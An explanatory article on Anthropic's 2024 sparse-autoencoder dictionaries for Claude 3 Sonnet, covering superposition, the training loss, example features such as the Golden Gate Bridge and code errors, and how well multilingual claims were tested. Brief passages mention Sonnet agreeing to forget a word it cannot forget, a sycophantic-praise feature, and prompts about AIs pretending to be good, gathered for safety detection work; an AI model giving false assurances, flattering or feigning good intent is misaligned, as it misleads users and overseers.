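# Multilingual and image-responsive features in Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

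## What did Anthropic train in 2024, and what is a feature?

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. Like other large language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the text that comes next. The model learned in training how to compute the intermediate numbers. No engineer assigned them meanings, and a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

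On 21 May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, on its own website. The team trained three sparse autoencoders, which are two-layer networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as sums of simpler parts. Such a network is also called a dictionary, and the parts are called features. The largest dictionary has about 34 million features, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. The team hoped to find monosemantic features, which each respond to only one concept.

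### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, the pieces the model handles as single units. A common English word is often one token. Other scripts can break into smaller pieces. For example, in a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the Arabic letter ث became two tokens, one for each byte of its encoding. Models that accept images, such as Sonnet, convert each image into tokens too.

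For every token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so halfway through the model the list holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the whole list, such as "raise the first number by two and lower the ninth by one".

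Neurons sit inside the layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear rule to it and passes on one number, its activation. Since the rule acts on each neuron separately, it is reasonable to ask what an individual neuron responds to. There is less reason to ask this about the individual numbers in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If a random transformation replaced every number in the stream with a mixture of the old ones, and the mixing was undone where the next layer reads them, the model would behave exactly as before, even though the numbers in the stream would be completely different. Any meaning they carry must therefore lie in directions, and nothing makes the directions that correspond to single numbers special.

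Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An observer cannot tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of these the model is processing.

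### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The 2024 work is based on two hypotheses. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents each concept as a direction. If two concepts are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, then the network's activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen".

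"Linear" describes only how the network represents a result. Deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic may take complicated computation, but the hypothesis is that the network then represents the answer along a direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect this because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. A neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode.

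The superposition hypothesis adds that a network holds more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so it can keep at most $n$ concepts fully separate. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these directions has some interference, so when one concept is present, its neighbours appear to be slightly present as well. The interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, because two overlapping concepts will then seldom occur together. Sparsity seems a fair assumption about language, since very few sentences concern any particular bridge or chemical element.

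Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network, which they trained to compress five invented features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The recovery step used a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU was essential because it can remove small amounts of interference, and a purely linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not settle how far these results carry over to large networks.

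If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, each concept can't have its own neuron, so some neurons are polysemantic. Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires in two contexts.

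More recent work questions the older diagnosis. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata blames the muddled neurons in InceptionV1's last layers mainly on architectural flaws and weak tools for inspecting neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a language model's output, rather than what activates them, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both results weaken the argument that researchers had to abandon neurons. They apply less directly to the 2024 dictionaries, because Anthropic trained those on the residual stream, whose individual entries were never natural units.

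In a looser variant of the directions hypothesis, a concept may occupy a curved surface of several dimensions (a manifold) instead of a single line. Anthropic's team called this variant plausible in 2024, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examine how it would affect dictionaries in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A dictionary like the one Anthropic trained can still describe such a surface, but only in pieces, using multiple separate directions.

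### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses are true, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set. It may be possible to recover that set by looking for directions that can rebuild every vector a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and notes that this is an old problem, known as sparse dictionary learning. At about the same time, Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations. The work on Sonnet grew out of that study.

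Finding the best sparse description of a vector exactly is computationally intractable, and some approximate methods are more powerful than the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot use. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles an ordinary layer of the model, so the model can probably detect whatever the encoder can.

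The version for Sonnet works as follows.

The team normalised the activations by multiplying them all by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length of the vectors equals $D$, the dimension of the residual stream. Anthropic's April 2024 bulletin, *Circuits Updates*, states the condition slightly differently, as an average length of $\sqrt{D}$, and explains that normalisation is meant to make the penalty in the loss mean the same thing for models of different sizes.

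**Encoder.** For each feature $i$, the encoder has a list of weights and a bias, both of which it acquires in training. It multiplies the weights with the normalised vector $\mathbf{x}$, adds the bias and applies a ReLU:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

If a feature's sum is negative, its activation is exactly zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the evidence for the feature has to exceed.

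**Decoder.** Each of the $F$ features also has a vector of its own in the residual stream, $\mathbf{d}_i$. The decoder multiplies each vector by the feature's value, adds up the results and adds a constant vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

**Loss.** Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over the data:

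$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, increases with activation, so a feature stays active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features on every token. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the feature's decoder vector. Otherwise, the autoencoder could make $f_i$ ten times smaller and the vector ten times longer, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. In 2023 the team prevented this by fixing the length of every vector at one. It judged the switch to the weighted penalty the most important improvement in its training method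 since then. In the study of Sonnet, a feature's activation means the product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$.

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The April bulletin reports its effect on a dictionary for a four-layer model's residual stream. With $\lambda$ at 2, about 82 features were active on a typical token and the normalised error was 0.10. At 5, there were 33 active features and an error of 0.16, and at 10, there were 9 active features and an error of 0.25. The team used 5 for Sonnet. There is no theory for calculating the right value, and the team chose the one whose features seemed most useful to people studying them.

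### A worked example

In a small invented example, the residual stream has three numbers per token and the dictionary has four features, each with a decoder vector of length one. The encoder uses the same four vectors as its weights, with a bias of −0.3 for every feature, and the decoder's constant is zero. The token is "Lyon" in the sentence "We moved to Lyon in May", and its activation vector is (1.5, 1.0, 0.2).

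| Feature | Decoder vector | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Moving house | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Formal style | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.7 − 0.3 = −2.0 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder rebuilds the token as 1.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 0.7, 0). This misses the true vector by (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), a squared error of 0.22. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a value that suits such a small space, the penalty is 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 and the loss is 1.36. A perfect reconstruction would set France to 1.5, moving house to 1.0 and formal style to 0.2, but its penalty alone would be 1.62. Training minimizes the loss, so it leads to the two-feature description, which leaves a little out. Both activations are also 0.3 too low. This fault, called shrinkage, also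 occurs in real dictionaries, and Anthropic listed it in April 2024 as something still to improve.

The fourth feature illustrates superposition. It has no dimension of its own, so it shares the two that France and moving house already use, and its direction points away from both. A token from a computer program activates it and pushes the other two features below zero, which the ReLU then sets to zero. If France and computer code occur together, each with a strength of 1.5, their vectors partly cancel, and both activations come out at 0.3 instead of the 1.2 that either concept would produce alone. A real residual stream has far more dimensions, so the overlaps between features can be much smaller.

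### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training on it takes less computation. They also suspected that models often spread a single feature over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of every earlier layer, so it should combine the pieces of such a feature that the model has computed by that point. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold more abstract concepts than the layers near the input or the output.

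| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. Some dead features may work but respond to something too rare to appear in the sample; the team treated them mostly as waste that better training could reduce. Having so many was a new problem, since the team had reported in the April bulletin that fewer than 1% of features were dead in dictionaries of up to a few million features. "34 million features" is the size of the largest dictionary as built, and about a third of those features activated on the sample.

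In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The unexplained part, up to 35%, affects how much of the model's behaviour the features can explain. The team had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so it used the training loss as a stand-in. The loss fell along a power law as computing power grew, and the team used that trend to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

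Each feature's name combines its dictionary and a serial number. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is 34M/31164353, meaning unit 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary.

To train the dictionaries, the team collected Sonnet's activations on text similar to part of the model's own training data. The text included no images and no conversations marked with human and assistant turns, even though the Sonnet under study was the finished chat model that customers were using at the time. The dictionaries were later applied to both images and conversations.

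Citing safety and commercial reasons, Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, omitted the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer in the study, so outsiders cannot check the figures by rebuilding the dictionaries. The study also appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 May 2026, two years after its original publication. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's substantial shift over the preceding year, from the long-term project of breaking models down into components towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

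### When is a feature monosemantic?

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Elhage and colleagues used it for a property of the input that a network represents. Their working definition was any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. In the study of Sonnet, a feature is a unit of the dictionary, made up of a row of encoder weights, a bias and a decoder vector. Researchers hope that the units match the properties, but training does not guarantee it because the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

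A dictionary feature also has no label at first. A person, or another language model, looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and proposes a description, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Calling the feature monosemantic means claiming that one such description covers everything it responds to. Elhage and colleagues had used the word for neurons that respond to a single feature. Anthropic's two studies made it a testable claim about dictionary features.

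Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. The remaining test is influence on behaviour, meaning whether changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the description. Influence is an independent check because the autoencoder trains only on activations, not on their effects. A feature could faithfully track a pattern in the text without the model using it.

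The 2023 study shows all three on a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at its highest activations. The feature was not fully sensitive to Arabic script. It was inactive on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature from the same dictionary was active in exactly those places. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues gave most weight to specificity because, they argued, the usual polysemantic neuron lacks it and is active on unrelated things.

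A computer can recognise Arabic script from a list of characters, but no such list exists for a landmark or an emotion. For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well samples of activating text matched a feature's description. They tried to show that each of their main example features was specific to its concept and influenced the model's behaviour. They dropped sensitivity, which had been one of the claims in 2023, because measuring it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept and they had no good way to generate one. This omission matters more for a feature that is supposed to work across languages and in pictures than it would in English alone. A bridge feature could activate only on bridges and still miss half the mentions of them in Korean, and no test of specificity would reveal this.

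## What did the features for landmarks, people and abstract ideas respond to?

Templeton and colleagues printed about five short text excerpts for most of the features they name. They picked these from the twenty inputs that activated each feature most strongly. The excerpts come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard public text collections, and many read like film subtitles or forum comments. They show what activates a feature most strongly, but the feature may behave differently on ordinary tokens. For a few features, the team also wrote its own test inputs, and those tests are more informative than the excerpts.

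### Landmarks and countries

Almost all of the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, are on references to the bridge. The feature responds more weakly to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. All five excerpts for the feature name the bridge. One is about hurrying to reach it before sunset, and another comes from a conversation about a fort beneath it.

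The 1M dictionary has a broader feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, 1M/887839. Its excerpts mention the Egyptian pyramids, the Alamo, the Louvre and the San Diego Zoo. The team reports that it also responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

The team labelled a third feature, 1M/3, "transit infrastructure". It responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges "and even wormholes", and at low activations to assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The printed excerpts are all about bridges, tunnels and an aqueduct. A label such as "ways across or through an obstacle" would fit these excerpts at least as well, and it would also cover the wormholes and through-holes, which are odd examples of transit infrastructure. The published examples are not enough to choose between the two labels.

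The 34M dictionary has features for countries, including Rwanda (34M/805282), Iceland (34M/32188099), Belgium and Canada. Templeton and colleagues report that many of these respond to descriptions of the country as well as to its name. In one excerpt for the Belgium feature, someone in a chat room calls their home a "weird small country" and then mentions waffles, chocolate and fries. A feature for California, 1M/81163, is most active on the text after the word "California" and less active on the word itself. Such features seem to track what a passage is about rather than just detect a name.

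### People, and what was shown about them

The published person features come from the 4M dictionary and are for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Rosalind Franklin. According to the team, they respond to descriptions of the person and to relevant historical context. For example, one Earhart excerpt mentions a disappearance in 1937 during an attempt to fly around the world, but her name does not appear in the visible text.

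That excerpt is weaker evidence than it looks because a language model processes each token using all the text before it. If the name appeared a paragraph earlier, the model would already have linked "her" to that person. A stricter test would use a description with no name anywhere in the text. Templeton and colleagues do not describe such a test for the person features.

Anthropic made a wider claim in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, the announcement that accompanied the study. After listing features for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in code, it said that "these features are multimodal and multilingual", responding to images of the entity and to its name or description in many languages. Its only example was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which it showed responding to text in six languages and to an image.

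In the study, the team ran the bridge feature on translated sentences from Wikipedia and showed pictures that activate that feature and several others, including those for tourist attractions and transit. Neither the study nor the announcement describes a person feature responding to a photograph or to text in a language other than English. All thirty excerpts for the six people are in English, as are all twenty for the four countries.

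The statement about Rosalind Franklin may still be true. Each feature's ID in the study links to a larger random sample of its activations, so the team could examine far more text than it printed. But a reader who accepts the statement is mostly generalising from the Golden Gate Bridge example.

### Inner conflict, flattery and errors in code

The team found the inner-conflict feature, 1M/284095, while studying a conversation in which a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet agreed, although it cannot forget something still in the conversation. The feature was active just before Sonnet's reply. In the printed excerpts, one character is in "a terrible quandary", another is "so torn", and a forum user feels conflicted about arbitration clauses. The wording and subject vary between excerpts, so the feature does not depend on a particular word.

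The excerpts for the sycophantic praise feature, 1M/847723, include a toast to the "most popular Emperor Nero" and the line "Your wisdom is unquestionable". In another, a speaker thanks someone and calls him generous and gracious, which might be sincere. Excerpts this short can show that the feature responds to lavish praise, but they are weaker evidence that the praise is insincere, as "sycophantic" implies. The 34M dictionary has a separate feature for mockery, 34M/19415708, with excerpts such as "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!"

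The team tested the code-error feature, 1M/1013764, most carefully. They first noticed it on a short Python function that should add two numbers called `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelt variable onwards. It could have been responding to many things, so the team changed one aspect of the input at a time.

| Input | Feature active? | Explanation that the result counts against |
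|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in a C function and in a Scheme function | Yes | It responds only to Python |
| "turn rihgt" in a request about walking directions, in English | No | It responds to any typing error |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names in code |
| A call that asks a function to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names in code |

The team then looked through texts that activate the feature and found code that overflows an array, adds a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer (one that points nowhere) or asserts that 1 equals 2. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, but did not claim that it covers all of them. They suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

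Some of the strongest excerpts are not ordinary mistakes. One contains the command `exit 1`, which a program uses to deliberately report that it has failed. Another calls a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, whose author clearly meant it to crash. "Code that fails" might therefore describe the feature better than "bugs". The tests in the table fit both descriptions, since the failing inputs were also mistakes. There are few tests, and the only one in English prose concerns spelling, so they don't show whether the feature responds to a conversation about bugs.

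As with human languages, the team considered whether features carried over between programming languages. Features for Python syntax did so to some extent for Java, a related language, but not for more distant languages such as Haskell. The team guessed that more abstract features would span more languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example it had found.

The team tested a feature for addition, 1M/697189, by defining a function called `bar` that adds its two inputs. The feature was active on the name `bar` where the program later used it, but inactive there when the team changed the definition so that `bar` multiplied. It was active again when `bar` called a second function that adds, and inactive when the second function multiplied. Since the name `bar` is the same in all four programs, the feature must depend on something the model computed from the definitions.

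### Joining concrete cases to abstract discussion

Templeton and colleagues also report that features "often respond to both abstract discussion and concrete examples of a concept". Their main example is a feature for security vulnerabilities, 1M/570621, which responds both to code that contains a vulnerability and to general discussion of them. The two kinds of text may have few words in common, as with C code that copies a string into too small a block of memory and an essay on why such mistakes are dangerous.

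The team is interested in features that respond to both general discussion of a thing and specific cases of it because they could help with safety. Researchers may have no recorded example of a dangerous behaviour they want to detect inside a model, but people have written about most dangers in general terms. If one feature responds to both, a dictionary trained on the general discussion might also detect the specific case when it happens.

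The published evidence that features respond to both concrete examples and abstract discussion is thin, and the team calls the observation very preliminary. The team found the security feature partly by using samples of secure and vulnerable code, so the feature had to respond to code to be found. Its response to discussion is the new finding, but the team gives no figures for it, such as the share of general articles on security that activate the feature. The same dictionary has a separate feature, 1M/598678, for the word "vulnerability" in the context of security, so abstract discussion has at least one feature that it doesn't share with faulty code.

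Outside security, the printed excerpts for a feature tend to be either instances of a concept or discussions of it, not both. The excerpts for sycophantic praise are all instances of praise. Those for a feature about gender bias in professions, 34M/24442848, are mainly remarks about how many nurses or teachers are women. This does not contradict the team's claim, because five excerpts are a small sample, but it means the claim rests largely on the team's reading of examples it did not print.

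### How the team found the features

The dictionaries have far too many features for people to read through, so the team mainly started from a concept, wrote a prompt about it and checked which features were most active on a chosen token.

The most active features are often uninteresting ones for punctuation, grammar or individual words. To filter these out, the team kept features that were active on every prompt in a positive set, which contained the concept, and often removed any that were also active on negative prompts, which were similar but lacked it. Claude models wrote the prompts for some topics, including a set of examples of AIs pretending to be good. Negative prompts were particularly important for pictures, since some features were active on many images regardless of content. This style of search was informal, but for the security feature the team trained a linear classifier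 to tell secure code from vulnerable code using feature activations, and looked for features that separated the two.

Once the team had one interesting feature, it could look for others with similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

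The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A feature's nearest neighbours are the features with which it has the highest cosines.

A further method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. The team gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens, "Sacramento" (the right answer) and "Albany". With $\ell$ for a token's score, the attribution of feature $i$ is

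$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how much the difference between the scores changes with a small change in the residual stream. The whole expression therefore estimates how much the preference for Sacramento would fall if the feature were switched off. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked only 70th by activation on this prompt, and the one for California ranked 97th. Both were among the five features whose removal had the largest effect, so a search by activation alone would probably have missed them. The team described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and the method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

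All of these searches were easier because a language model had written a short label for each feature. The team compares the labels to variable names in a program, which is a fair description of how much to trust them. Robert AIZI, who had also trained sparse autoencoders, objects in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024) that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". AIZI says the code-error feature, for example, also responds to many things that are not errors, but reports no test of this. The objection is sound even without a test, because a label based on a feature's strongest examples may not describe its weaker ones.

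There is also a selection effect, because searching for a feature that fits a chosen concept will produce good fits, however common or rare they are among the millions of other features. The team says it chose the first four features it examined, which were for the Golden Gate Bridge, tourist attractions, transit and brain sciences, because they were straightforward to interpret, and it did not present them as typical.

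### Five features on one word

The simplest kind of search produced some of the best evidence about how features relate to concepts. The team gave Sonnet the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the five features most active on the token "Bridge", strongest first.

| Feature | Responds to | Published example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge | – |
| 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages | "мосту" (Russian) |
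| 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | – |
| 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, in several languages | "Königin-Luise-Brücke" (German) |
| 34M/27724527 | Names of famous landmarks | Machu Picchu, Times Square |

The features all activate on this token, but judging by their descriptions, they should respond differently to others. "Golden Gate Park" should activate the third feature but not the second, and "a bridge over the stream" should activate the second but not the third. "Tower Bridge" should activate the second, fourth and fifth. The team did not publish tests of these predictions.

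The example is compatible with "one concept, one feature" if that means each feature responds to only one concept. Each of the five descriptions is coherent, even if most people wouldn't think to list "a bridge's name, at the word for bridge" as a concept. The example is not compatible with each concept having only one feature, because the bridge's identity, its type, its fame and the words of its name all have their own features on this token. Calling 34M/31164353 "the" Golden Gate Bridge feature is convenient, but several other features are also active when the bridge comes up. At least two of them also respond to more than one language, so a multilingual response can come from a feature for a word as well as from a feature for a landmark.

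The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Anthropic's announcement also lists neighbours for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, Alfred Hitchcock's film set in the city. Hardly any of these resemble a bridge, but most are connected with the same region, so closeness between feature directions seems to reflect association at least as much as similarity of kind.

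Larger dictionaries divide this neighbourhood into finer features. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same effect in their small model and called it feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, but the team found no related features nearby in the 1M dictionary. All three dictionaries were trained on the same Sonnet model, so the number of San Francisco concepts found depends partly on how many features the team chose to train.

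Many concepts have no feature of their own. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. The team also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found that frequency in the training text was the main factor in whether a concept had its own feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention in every 12 million tokens.

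A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. The team gives the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A search for a New York City feature would then find nothing.

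## How well was it shown that a feature responds to one concept in many languages?

Templeton and colleagues published one direct test on translated text. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and removed any English in brackets, where such articles often give a landmark's English name. The bridge feature was strongly active on these sentences, and on each of the six they printed, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

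Ranking first is harder than just being active, because the bridge feature had to outrank the usual features for grammar, punctuation and particular words. A feature for suspension bridges or for Korean text could easily have averaged higher.

The six sentences name the bridge in different ways.

| Language | Name in the sentence | How the name relates to the English one |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 金門大橋 | Translation |
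| Japanese | ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ, 金門橋 | Phonetic copy, then translation |
| Korean | 골든게이트 교, 금문교 | Phonetic copy of "Golden Gate", then translation |
| Russian | мост золотые ворота | Translation |
| Vietnamese | Cầu Cổng Vàng, Kim Môn kiều | Two translations |
| Greek | γεφυρα γκολντεν γκειτ | Phonetic copy of "Golden Gate" |

Shared spelling cannot explain the result, because five of the six languages use other scripts and the Vietnamese names, though written in Latin letters, share no words with the English one. Similar sound is harder to rule out. A model that has learned how Greek letters correspond to Latin ones could match γκολντεν γκειτ to "Golden Gate" without using any knowledge of the bridge. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese sentences are better evidence because they translate the name, although the Chinese sentence also contains a phonetic copy of "California" and the Russian sentence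 contains one of the start of "San Francisco".

The team fairly called the test a "basic check". It covers one feature for one very famous proper noun, and Sonnet had probably read some of these Wikipedia sentences in training. The team does not say how many languages it tried, or whether another feature ranked first in any of them. It also published no matched sentences about other bridges. In English, the feature is weakly active on similar bridges, so it might well respond a little to a Korean sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge, but the test does not show how much weaker that response would be than the response to one about the Golden Gate Bridge.

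The paper's introduction makes the much broader claim that many features are multilingual, but gives no count. Apart from the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the clearest examples are the two features for the word "bridge", each with only one non-English example.

### What a fuller test would need

A test of the general claim would need several things that the Wikipedia check lacks:

- Features chosen at random, or at least before anyone has seen how they respond to other languages.
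- Ordinary concepts as well as famous names. The Golden Gate Bridge is the same object in every language, whereas a word like "conflict" has several partial translations.
- Newly written sentences, some of which describe the concept without naming it.
- Matched controls in the same language, such as a Japanese sentence about the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge.
- Languages with little text on the web.

For each language, researchers could then report how often a feature is active on sentences about its concept and how often it is active on the controls. They could also use steering to test whether changing the feature has the same effect on the model's output in each language.

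Sonnet's Python syntax features partly carried over to Java but not to Haskell, which is a reason to test multilingual features on distant and rare languages. Anthropic's team had picked these features mainly because they were active on Python examples, and it gave no figures for the other languages. The comparison with human languages is loose, since Haskell may have no equivalent of a given piece of Python syntax, while nearly every human language can describe a bridge. Still, a feature that responds to a concept in two languages may not respond to it in a third that resembles them less.

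### "The opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese

Anthropic returned to the subject in March 2025 with a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It learns to replace the neurons in every layer, rather than to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another on the way to an answer. Because its features differ from those in the Sonnet dictionaries, the results cannot confirm what any particular Sonnet feature does.

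The team asked Haiku to complete a sentence meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" in the three languages, and traced which features led to the answer. The team labelled 27 of these features multilingual. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to appear in all three diagrams of the computation after the team removed the minor parts. The model therefore used many of the same features in each language, but the features that mattered most differed.

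The team then swapped groups of features while the model was running.

| Part of the task | Features suppressed | Features put in their place | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonyms | Synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

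The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they produced correct French and Chinese answers. This is stronger evidence of sharing than activation alone, because it shows that later parts of the model can use the same features in all three languages. However, the synonym swap required unnaturally high activation. The team raised the synonym features to six times their usual level, and the answer changed in each language at about four times the usual level.

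Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation. The multilingual features for "say large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. For those languages, the model relied more on additional features that promote a word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes.

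To measure sharing more generally, they had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two texts, their overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

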